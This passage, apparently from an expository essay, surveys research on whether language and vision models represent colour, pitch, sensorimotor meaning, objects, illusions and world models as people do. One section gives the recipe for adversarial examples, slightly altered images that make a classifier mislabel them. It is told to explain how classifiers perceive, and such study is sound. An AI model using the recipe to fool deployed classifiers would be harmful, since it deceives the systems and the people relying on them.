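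When the researchers plotted GPT-4's colour judgments so that similar colours were close together, the colours formed the colour wheel. GPT-3's pitch judgments formed a spiral, with each turn bringing tones an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, back near each other. Tones generally seem less alike the further apart they are in pitch, but Western listeners hear tones an octave apart as especially similar.

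The human data on pitch were new, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised published results. When the researchers also shifted the tones slightly so that they no longer matched standard musical notes, GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.95. The colour test used hex codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could calculate the similarity of two colours without knowing anything else about them. With names such as "amber" instead of codes, GPT-4 still reached 0.79. It did no better with pictures of the colours, reaching 0.77, but it was not given the three examples in that test.

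The language of the prompt also affected how the models divided up colours. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 used both when asked in Russian. But its naming was less humanlike than its similarity judgments. In English, it mostly chose "turquoise" for 46 of 330 colour samples, while people did so for 15. Its naming also got worse when the researchers replaced hex codes with other colour coordinates, which suggests that it relied heavily on hex codes in web pages.

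Text evidently contains much of the structure of colour and pitch, including relations few people describe explicitly. But a system could know how red relates to orange without knowing which objects are red, or how much their redness matters to people.

### Ratings of feeling, sensing and moving

Xu, Peng and colleagues tested a much wider range of words. They compared ratings of about 4,400 words by four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, with ratings from two large surveys of people. The words were rated on 18 dimensions. Seven, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, weren't directly about the senses or movement. Six covered the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five covered movement of different body parts, such as the hands or feet.

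The models initially replied that they had no body and couldn't experience a word by sensing or moving, so the researchers changed the question to how much "human beings" experience each thing. The answers measure what a model can report about people's experience, as did those of the blind participants who rated how visual things are for "people".

For each model and dimension, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They counted the comparisons in which they found no reliable sign of this:

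| Kind of dimension | Comparisons in which the model did no worse |
|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 produced all six sensory and motor successes. This standard is also fairly easy to meet, because individual ratings vary a lot. A model that always gives the typical answer can agree with most people better than they agree with one another, as GPT-4 did on how pleasant words are. The representational similarity analysis also found the closest match on the dimensions that were neither sensory nor motor.

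Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about which body parts they use, since readers already know that kicking involves a foot. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does.

Larger models have since closed much of the gap for the senses but not for movement. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste, emotion and self-motion. The ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The human ceiling, the estimated correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of people, was about 0.87.

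On the sensory dimensions, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 tested scored −0.09 and the largest 0.70, while several leading models scored above 0.85. Size didn't make the same difference for self-motion, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39. Self-motion was the only motor dimension, so the scores don't show which movements the models have difficulty with.

A model with a low score may have the relevant knowledge but use the rating scale badly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small multimodal model, further on human ratings. Before this training, its ratings of how visual each word is had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. In a representational similarity analysis of English words, the training raised its match with people from 0.19 to 0.72.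 Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, so the model had not just memorized ratings for English words. Training on sensory questions in a question-and-answer format helped much less. The model may have learned new facts about the senses from the ratings, or only how to express what it had already learned from text.

### What comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also gave the same 21 models a task that, unlike a rating task, doesn't specify which dimension to consider. They asked the models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns from a German study. The instructions gave the example of "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A hug is something people can sense, friends are social and joy is an inner state. The sun has only a loose, symbolic connection to sympathy, so it counts as a verbal association.

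Each model answered ten times. For each category, the researchers correlated how often the model mentioned it with how often people did across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. A model could therefore mention emotions as often as people do overall and still score badly if it mentioned them for the wrong words.

| | Inner states | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
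|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

No model scored above 0.38. The best was Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, and larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. All the models listed too many verbal associations and too few inner states.

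A second experiment used 235 abstract English words and a different way of sorting the answers. The task was to give five clues that would help a partner guess the word, without using mere associations. The best model reached 0.37, against a human ceiling of 0.92. In both experiments, the models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's, perhaps because developers train the models on similar texts and in similar ways.

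Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract concepts because models did better on concrete words. It seems more accurate to say that the gap is larger for abstract words, since models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on concrete words, compared with a human ceiling of 0.92.

Models still did better at rating than at listing when the researchers looked only at the 93 words and three categories that the tasks shared. On average, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. A representational similarity analysis of the same words gave average correlations of 0.49 for rating and 0.10 for listing.

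Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the dimensions of human experience when someone names them, but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. They also found some of this information inside two small Gemma models by using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into interpretable features. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with human ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. When the researchers strengthened a feature related to social life, the share of social properties in the model's answers rose by 14.7 percentage points.

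This is roughly what you would expect if people think about abstract words partly by re-enacting experiences. Someone who reads "justice" may remember an argument or feel angry, and write that down. A language model has no such memories. When the researchers asked three leading models to recall personally experiencing each thing, the models' answers became even less like people's.

The results don't establish that people re-enact anything, though. Someone could list "anger" for "justice" simply because they know that injustice makes people angry. A list also doesn't show everything a system represents. A person who has just written a dictionary entry might also list more associations and fewer feelings without having lost any concepts.

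### Is the comparison fair?

The human ceilings may make the models look worse than they are, because they describe how well the averages of two groups agree. Averages are much more stable than any one person's answers. In the second experiment, about 30 people responded to each word. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, relates the reliability of a group's average, R, to the typical correlation between two individuals, r:

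R = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With n = 30 people and R = 0.92, r is about 0.28. A single person's answers would correlate with the group average at about √(0.28 × 0.92) ≈ 0.5. The best model's 0.37 is much closer to 0.5 than to 0.92. But each model answered ten times, which removes some of the randomness, and a person who did the same would probably score above 0.5. Comparing the models with a group therefore explains only part of the gap.

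A single model's answers may also be more like one person's than a crowd's. Chlapanis and colleagues allowed for this by pooling the answers of all 21 models in the first experiment, but the correlation with people rose only to 0.39. Pooling helped little because the models mostly differed from people in the same direction, so their differences didn't cancel out.

Another possible cause of the gap is the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A chatbot learns to be informative, which could encourage it to give something like a definition instead of a first association. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the same prompt to chat models and their base versions, which had been through only the first stage of training. The base version of Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 and the chat version 0.37. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the scores were 0.45 and 0.36. The base versions also listed more inner states,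 though still fewer than people did.

Chat training therefore seems to explain part of the difference, at least in these two small models. This is uncertain because base models needed extra examples to follow the task, and the choice of examples affected their answers. The base versions of the leading commercial models aren't available for testing.

The wording of the task also matters somewhat. Asking for the first things "an ordinary person" would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.34 but did not change GPT-5.4's result. When asked for 12 properties instead of four, the models still mentioned inner states at about half the human rate or less.

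A Gemini model sorted the answers into categories and could have made errors, but when humans sorted three models' answers, the correlations were almost the same. In the first experiment, the human participants answered in German and the models in English. Some associations differ between languages, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the second experiment had a similar result.

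### Objects without their colours

Chat models learn from people's feedback as well as from text, so tests on them can't show what models learn from predicting text alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied only base models, mainly Llama 3 70B, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*.

Researchers gave the model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it predict the word, in this case "moon". Given 24 examples of the task, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time. They then tested how well the internal representation it formed from each description predicted people's judgments.

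The model's representations put objects into the same broad categories as people did, such as animals or food, 91% of the time. The researchers also used the representations to predict ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals. On 48 of the scales, the predictions had a correlation above 0.5 with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.82.

Language models did less well at picking the odd one out of three objects. The model's representations predicted people's choices 52.4% of the time. Guessing would get 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any prediction to about 67.7%. The predictions were least accurate for choices that people had based on colour or texture. A separate analysis found that the largest gaps in the model's representations concerned colour, followed by texture and shape.

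The human participants saw photographs, whereas the model had only descriptions. Participants shown a green apple could match it with a lime, but the word "apple" does not specify a color. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the model lacking details visible in the photographs, rather than having a poorer concept of apples.

The colour result seems to conflict with the colour wheel that Marjieh and colleagues recovered because the two tasks require different knowledge. For the colour wheel, the model is given two colours and judges how they are related, while the other task requires it to work out the colours of objects and give them about as much weight as people do. People born blind similarly have a good grasp of how colours relate but are less certain which things have them.

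Chat models also organise objects in partly human ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes research by Du and others, who collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of 1,854 objects from people, an early version of ChatGPT and a multimodal Gemini model. They summarised each set of judgments with 66 dimensions, many of which were easy to interpret. Some concerned kinds of things, such as animals, and others appearance, such as fine patterns. A model can evidently learn from text that appearance matters, even if it gets some of the details wrong.

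### Do pictures help?

If models miss colour and texture because they learn from text, training on pictures should help. Xu, Peng and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had not. They also used people's ratings to measure how closely each dimension was related to vision. Ratings of how easy something is to imagine were closely related to vision, and ratings of taste were hardly related. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions closely related to vision. The strength of a dimension's relationship to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

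Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. They compared four multimodal models with the text-only models they were built from. Training on images raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points.

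The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The best scored 69%, while people scored 86%. The gap was entirely in the visual questions, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% and people scored 85%. Many of these questions required mentally rotating, folding or cutting a shape, so they tested spatial reasoning more than knowledge of how things look. On sound, touch, taste and smell, the model scored 92% and people scored 88%, although it had no access to these senses.

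The two studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. A model can rate the moon as highly visual because people write about seeing it, but such writing won't help it work out which way a 7 opens after someone turns it. Yang and colleagues think that ordinary captioned pictures teach models about surface features but little about such changes.

The studies also differ in what they compare. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images, and Xu, Peng and colleagues describe their analysis as a pilot because they couldn't isolate the effect of the images. Several results suggest that better learning from text explains much of the improvement:

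- GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste, which had almost no relationship to vision. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was far below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was about equal to it.
- Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over earlier models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste.
- DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4 on the ratings that Xu, Peng and colleagues collected.
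- Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only Qwen3 models with multimodal versions of the same size. The text-only models gave the more human ratings, with correlations of 0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair and 0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller.

Training on images may still help. The multimodal models that Yang and colleagues tested in pairs had learned from text first and images later. Gemini's developers trained it on both together, which might connect words and images more closely. Nobody can test this properly on today's leading models, because they have no text-only versions for comparison.

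Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language contains. If people have written down most of the information a rating task requires, a model trained on enough text will gain little from pictures on that task. Pictures may still help with details people seldom write down, such as the exact texture of a lemon's peel.

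Training on images changes how a model processes text. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compared multimodal models with the text-only models they were built from as both processed the same text. The multimodal models were better at predicting when readers' eyes would jump back to an earlier word, but predicted readers' brain activity about as well as the text-only models. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) argues that multimodal models fail to use their visual representations when a question comes as text, and that further training can partly correct this.

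## Do models that take in images see as people do?

Training on pictures can improve a model's answers without making it see as people do. A model might resemble people by giving the same answers, making the same mistakes, or using the same process, but doing one of these doesn't always mean doing the others. A calculator and a schoolchild can both get 56 for 7 × 8, but only the child is likely to sometimes get 54. We learn more about how the child multiplies from that mistake than from the right answer.

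### A cat with elephant skin

In the 2010s, most research on machine vision concerned image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. The best did about as well as people on some standard tests. Researchers then tested both people and classifiers on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always labeled that picture "cat", while many classifiers labeled it "elephant".

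This answer made sense for a system that had learned only to predict labels. In ordinary photographs, anything with elephant skin is an elephant, so a network can predict the label well from texture without relying on shape. When researchers repainted the training photographs in random artistic styles, texture no longer predicted the label, and the networks relied more on shape. The reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training pictures and was not a fixed limit of neural networks.

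Adversarial examples are harder to explain away. These are pictures that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. A simple recipe is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

where x is the list of numbers that make up the picture and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient, ∇L, shows for each number whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. The recipe changes every number by the same tiny amount, ε, in the harmful direction. A small picture may contain 150,000 numbers. If each change raises the score of a wrong category by only 0.0001, together they raise it by 15.

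A 2019 experiment suggests that when altered photographs mislead a network, it is responding to useful patterns rather than meaningless noise. Researchers altered photographs until a network misclassified them, then replaced the true labels with the network's wrong ones. To a person, the new labels were obviously mistaken, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained on these photographs and labels did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

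The new network must have learned something about real cats from pictures in which people saw only dogs. The alterations contained faint patterns that also occur in photographs of cats, including photographs neither network had seen. People can't see these patterns, but for a system whose only task is to predict labels, they are good evidence. They resemble the imaginary infrared pattern that predicts which lemons will rot, except that they occur in ordinary photographs.

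A classifier can agree with people about almost every ordinary photograph while relying partly on different evidence, such as patterns in the pixels. In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) count this sensitivity to pixels among the illusions that only AI has. "Illusion" seems the wrong word when the pattern is really in the images, though it fits if the pattern is an accident of one network or one collection of photographs.

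### Lizards and leaves

Labels are a crude way to compare how people and networks see, since a network can label a lizard correctly without representing it as at all similar to a dog. The odd-one-out task, in which people pick the thing least like the other two, gives a finer comparison. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes how to apply the task to a network that wasn't built for it. The network turns each of three pictures into an embedding, and the researchers calculate how similar each pair of embeddings is. The picture outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out.

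Suppose a network gives these invented similarities:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Lizard and leaf | 0.6 |
| Lizard and dog | 0.4 |
| Leaf and dog | 0.1 |

The network paired the lizard with the leaf, leaving the dog as the odd one out. Most people would presumably choose the leaf, because the other two are animals.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that a standard image classifier made this kind of mistake. It represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. To find out how general the problem was, the researchers collected human judgments of three kinds of triplet. Some contained things from broadly different categories, some contained things from the same category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. They then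 retrained a range of vision networks to be more like people:

1. They took a large vision network and adjusted its embeddings to fit people's odd-one-out choices, including how much people disagreed. This "teacher" matched people's choices 61.7% of the time on new triplets, when disagreement among people limits any prediction to about 66.7%.
2. They used the teacher to group a large collection of photographs into clusters and draw new triplets from them.
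3. For each triplet, the teacher gave the probability that each picture was the odd one out.
4. They trained other networks, the "students", to give similar probabilities.

The training reduced a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for picture i, and qᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives the leaf 0.80, the dog 0.15 and the lizard 0.05, and the student gives them 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, D is about 0.84. D is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly.

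The table shows how often the networks chose the same picture as most people did.

| Kind of triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks already separated categories much as people do, which is unsurprising for classifiers trained on human labels. They were much worse at relating broad categories to one another, and the weakest did barely better than chance, which suggests that a network can learn to tell dogs from fish without learning that both are animals.

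After retraining, the networks matched the majority's choices on broad categories better than people matched one another. As with GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant words are, this shows only that the networks' answers were typical.

The retrained networks were also more often unsure about the same triplets as people. The researchers compared each network's entropy with how long people took to answer. Entropy measures the network's uncertainty and is highest when the three pairs in a triplet are equally similar. For broad categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 after. Sharing people's uncertainty is a closer likeness than giving the same answers, although the teacher model had learned from people's disagreements and the networks picked up some of this from it.

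Retraining the networks to make more human-like judgments also made them more useful. When a network had only one labelled example of each category to learn from, retraining improved its accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. Retraining also helped when the test pictures showed different varieties of a category from the training pictures. On a set of unaltered photographs that people find fairly easy but networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. A network that represents a lizard as an animal, and not as something leafy, can learn more about animals in general from one picture of a lizard.

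Other remedies worked less well. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs meant to reflect what people encounter had severe difficulty matching human judgments. Two Gemini models of the time, which had learned from text as well as pictures, did about as well as the better vision networks but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

It is debatable how much of this concerns seeing. Someone who groups a lizard with a dog may be using what they know about animals, not how the two look. Even people born blind know that robins are birds and infer from that what robins look like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* also reports that a linear transformation of a network's embeddings makes its choices substantially more like people's. Such a transformation can stretch, shrink or mix the embeddings' dimensions, but it can't add information about a picture.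 Much of the information people use must therefore have been in the networks already, but with too little weight.

### Being fooled in the same way

Visual illusions test whether a system makes the same mistakes as people. A grey patch looks lighter against a dark background than against a light one, and a circle looks bigger among small circles than among large ones. People make these mistakes because the brain judges brightness and size by comparison with the surroundings. This usually helps, for example by making a white shirt look white in both sun and shade. Yang, Ye and colleagues note that one illusion helps radiologists find faint lesions by exaggerating the contrast at the edge between two tissues.

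Some networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs responded to illusions of brightness and size in a similar way to people. Yang, Ye and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may arrive at similar shortcuts because both learn from natural scenes and have to extract useful information from limited input. If so, people and machines share some mistakes for related reasons, which is better evidence of similar processing than a correct label would be.

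Researchers trained other networks on human judgments of illusions. The networks came to reproduce those judgments closely, sometimes with a stronger effect than people reported. This shows that a machine can imitate human mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about why people make them, since the training rewarded the networks for making the same mistakes.

Models that have also learned from text can instead give the human answer because they have read about the illusion. Yang, Ye and colleagues describe a test with two arcs arranged as in a famous illusion where equal lengths look unequal, except that one arc really was longer. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a Qwen model still called it an illusion. They had apparently recognised the kind of picture and given the textbook explanation without comparing the arcs. A person could make the same mistake, but it would come from memory rather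 than sight.

This makes well-known illusions poor tests for such models. If a model answers that the two lines in a textbook figure are the same length, it may have measured them or memorized the caption. If it answers that one looks longer, it may be repeating what people usually say. Figures altered so that the memorized answer is wrong are more informative.

A few illusions probably can't work in a model as they do in people. In the "rotating snakes" picture, still rings of coloured shapes seem to turn, partly because the eyes keep making tiny involuntary movements. A model given a single still image has no eye movements. Its answer might be that the rings seem to turn, but at least part of the human cause would be missing.

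### What would you call this colour?

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) repeated a classic colour-naming experiment with six small open models. The models saw plain patches of colour, without objects or lighting that could suggest an answer. On 111 strong, typical colours, the models agreed with people 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330, which includes paler and in-between shades, their agreement with two mathematical models of human colour naming was 64% to 83%.

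The researchers then showed the models 957 colours and asked them to name each one 100 times. Just 21 names made up about two-thirds of all the answers. One model called a wide range of blues "blue", while people had distinct names for them. Models that made finer distinctions mostly added words such as "light" or "dark", and seldom used separate names such as "crimson".

Some models also named colours inconsistently. Qwen2.5 had 14 names that it gave to at least one colour in half or more of the trials, but only two that it gave to the same colour every time. GLM4.1V had a smaller vocabulary but used it more consistently, with 24 such names.

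A model that calls every shade of blue "blue" may still represent the differences between them. People also vary in how many colour words they use, and someone who has never learned the word "teal" can still see teal. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that the choice of language model affected the colour names a system gave, independently of how it processed the image. Their results therefore show that these models name colours differently from people, which is only indirect evidence that they see colours differently. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, which may do better.

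### Puzzles for children

Until recently, the models that earlier sections described as good at reporting what people see were surprisingly bad at perceiving images themselves. *HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested nine multimodal models on pairs of letters and digits hidden in patterns of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness. All nine did much worse than people. Conventional vision programs also did better than the multimodal models, so the puzzles weren't too hard for machines in general.

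*Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* traced a similar failure to the vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into embeddings. A small Qwen model learned perception tasks of this kind only when the training included the encoder. Training the language part alone soon stopped helping, although it was enough for more traditional image-reasoning tests. At least in this model, the language part couldn't make up for information the encoder failed to pass on.

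*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with people. It is a set of 388 puzzles based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and the puzzles need little language or general knowledge. In one, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to say which bin each object belongs in. Others involve finding a matching shape, counting stacked blocks or working out what an object looks like from the side.

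When the test appeared in January 2026, 16 adults scored 94.1% on average, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. By July, scores were much higher. The table combines the January results with those in the model card for *Kimi K3*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

| | Score on BabyVision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | July, with Python |
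| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | July, with Python |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | July, with Python |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | January |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | January |

The leading models in July thus scored within a few points of adults, and developers have since released newer ones. But the January and July scores aren't directly comparable, because the July models could write and run Python programs, while the January study describes no such tools. A program can enlarge part of a picture, measure the distance between two points or follow a line from pixel to pixel.

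The model card gives only scores with Python for BabyVision, but it gives scores with and without Python for some other visual tests. On ZeroBench, a hard test, Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. On a test of mathematics with pictures, it raised the score only from 94.8% to 98.6%. The improvement on BabyVision could therefore come mostly from tools, mostly from better vision, or from both. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles once the test was public.

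The BabyVision paper's results don't support its claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, tried only 20 of the puzzles. On these, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the average three-year-old but about 20 points worse than the average six-year-old, so the three-year-olds must have been even further behind the six-year-olds. Still, most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds, which is striking for systems that could answer university-level questions.

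### Why the January models failed

The January models made more mistakes than people did, and different ones. Adults scored lowest on unfolding cubes (78%) and finding two identical figures (80%). Gemini also did poorly at finding identical figures (15%), but it scored only 21% at counting stacked blocks, which the adults always got right. In the puzzle with the bins, it swapped the cup's line with the apple core's at a crossing. Its explanation described each line's path in words, turn by turn, whereas a person would probably follow the line with their eyes or a finger.

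Chen, Xie and colleagues think the models failed because they turned pictures into words too early. A phrase such as "curves down and to the left" fits many lines, so a model that relies on it can easily end up on the wrong line. The models' explanations fit this account, but a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how it reached an answer.

Two other results suggest that words were only part of the problem. A large Qwen model that reasoned in words before answering scored 22.2%, slightly better than the 19.5% scored by a version that didn't. The researchers also let image generators answer by drawing on the picture, which should avoid the need for words. The best generator solved 18.3% of a subset of the puzzles and none of the mazes. The generators were different systems from the ones that answered in words, but drawing clearly didn't remove the difficulty. Poor vision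 encoders would explain the difficulty at least as well as the need for words would.

### Equal scores by different routes

Some of the newest models have caught up with people on visual tasks that take longer. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent draws a floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs of its interior. Scores run from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score.

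The two could still have gone wrong in different flats. A standard way to check for shared mistakes is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 visual questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so they would match on about 68. If they actually match on 84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value near 0 would mean that they missed the same questions little or no more often than chance would predict, even though their scores were equal. Overall scores, such as those for BabyVision in July, don't show how much the mistakes overlap.

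Equal scores do not show that two systems work the same way, even when both are machines. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, letting them run code and inspect the images with tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. The models reached some correct answers after a brief look and others after explicit measurement.

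People can usually follow a line or match a shape without measuring. They do sometimes measure, and someone who holds a ruler against an illusion is still seeing it. But a model that needs a program to follow the line or match the shape is using a different process, however good its answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems combine inputs such as text and images in ways qualitatively unlike human cognition.

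The case that models process images as people do is strongest for the object-recognition networks that picked up illusions of brightness and size without being taught them. But different mechanisms could produce similar responses. To test whether the mechanisms are alike, researchers would have to change the part of a network that responds to the surroundings of a grey patch, see whether the illusion disappears, and then compare that part with what neuroscientists know about human vision.

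## Do models work out how the world works, or only imitate descriptions of it?

A language model might answer that ice cools a drink just because many of its training texts say so. Or it might represent something about ice, heat and drinks, and work out the answer from that. The answer would be the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which happened.

Researchers usually test this in two stages. First they train a probe, a small separate program, to read a fact about the world from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. For a network that has processed the moves of a board game, the fact might be where the pieces are. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A person's accent contains information about where they grew up, but they don't use it when giving directions.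 The researchers then alter the activations until the probe's output matches a different state of the world, let the network continue, and check whether its behaviour fits the new state.

### A game without a board

The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Anyone who has only a list of moves therefore has to work out which discs have since changed colour.

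Othello-GPT received only such lists, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorized games, since the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained the network again.

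A flexible probe could read the contents of the squares from the trained network with an error rate of 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so it wasn't working out the board by itself. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers chose one disc and repeatedly adjusted the activations:

x′ = x − α∇L

Here x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with that disc's colour flipped, and α sets the step size. The method resembles the one used to make adversarial examples, but it changes the network's internal state instead of its input. The network's predictions then shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used its representation of the board to predict moves.

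Simpler probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, because the first researchers had looked for black and white discs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Neel Nanda and others found that the network instead represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Once researchers looked for those categories, simple methods worked. Evidently, a network can represent its world well in categories that people don't expect.

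The representation also isn't stored in one place. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares it to notes on scratch paper, which successive layers fill in and use at the same time.

### A bad map or a lost driver?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues studied a larger world, the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. They turned taxi journeys into lists of directions such as "north" and "north-west", and trained networks to predict the next direction from the start, the destination and the directions so far. The networks were built for this purpose and had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The leading language models are far larger and learn from much more varied data.

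One network learned from the shortest routes between places. For new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, only 66% of its routes remained valid. When they replaced 10%, the figure fell to 6%.

Another network, trained on routes that wandered at random, handled detours much better. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes it produced, the map looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and some could exist only as flyovers above other streets. The researchers also brought the network to the same intersection by two different routes. A driver with a coherent map would accept the same onward journeys either way, but the network did so only about half the time. The researchers concluded that it had not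 recovered the true map.

This conclusion now looks wrong for the network whose map they drew. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. They also tested whether changing the network's represented position changed its choice of turn. In each of 200 scenes, they picked two intersections next to the destination that required different final turns, and switched the represented position from one to the other. In 93% of the scenes, the network then chose the right turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they substituted a random intersection.

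The network also had what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the destination's direction. When they fixed the compass to north, the taxi went north. After they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

The network made errors when it lost track of its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for one is weak, the signal for another can override it. This happened mostly late in long journeys when the destination was still far away, a situation that was rare in training. The network could then make a turn that would have been legal only elsewhere. Many of these mix-ups did not cause an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position,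 the share of journeys that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Beckmann and colleagues could, however, reliably identify only 13% to 17% of intersections in the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, so the original criticism of these networks still seems fair. They gave the best directions under normal conditions but had the worst maps. People who always take the same efficient route to work may likewise know a city less well than those who wander.

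### Ellipses without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. This made their positions predictable but didn't explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

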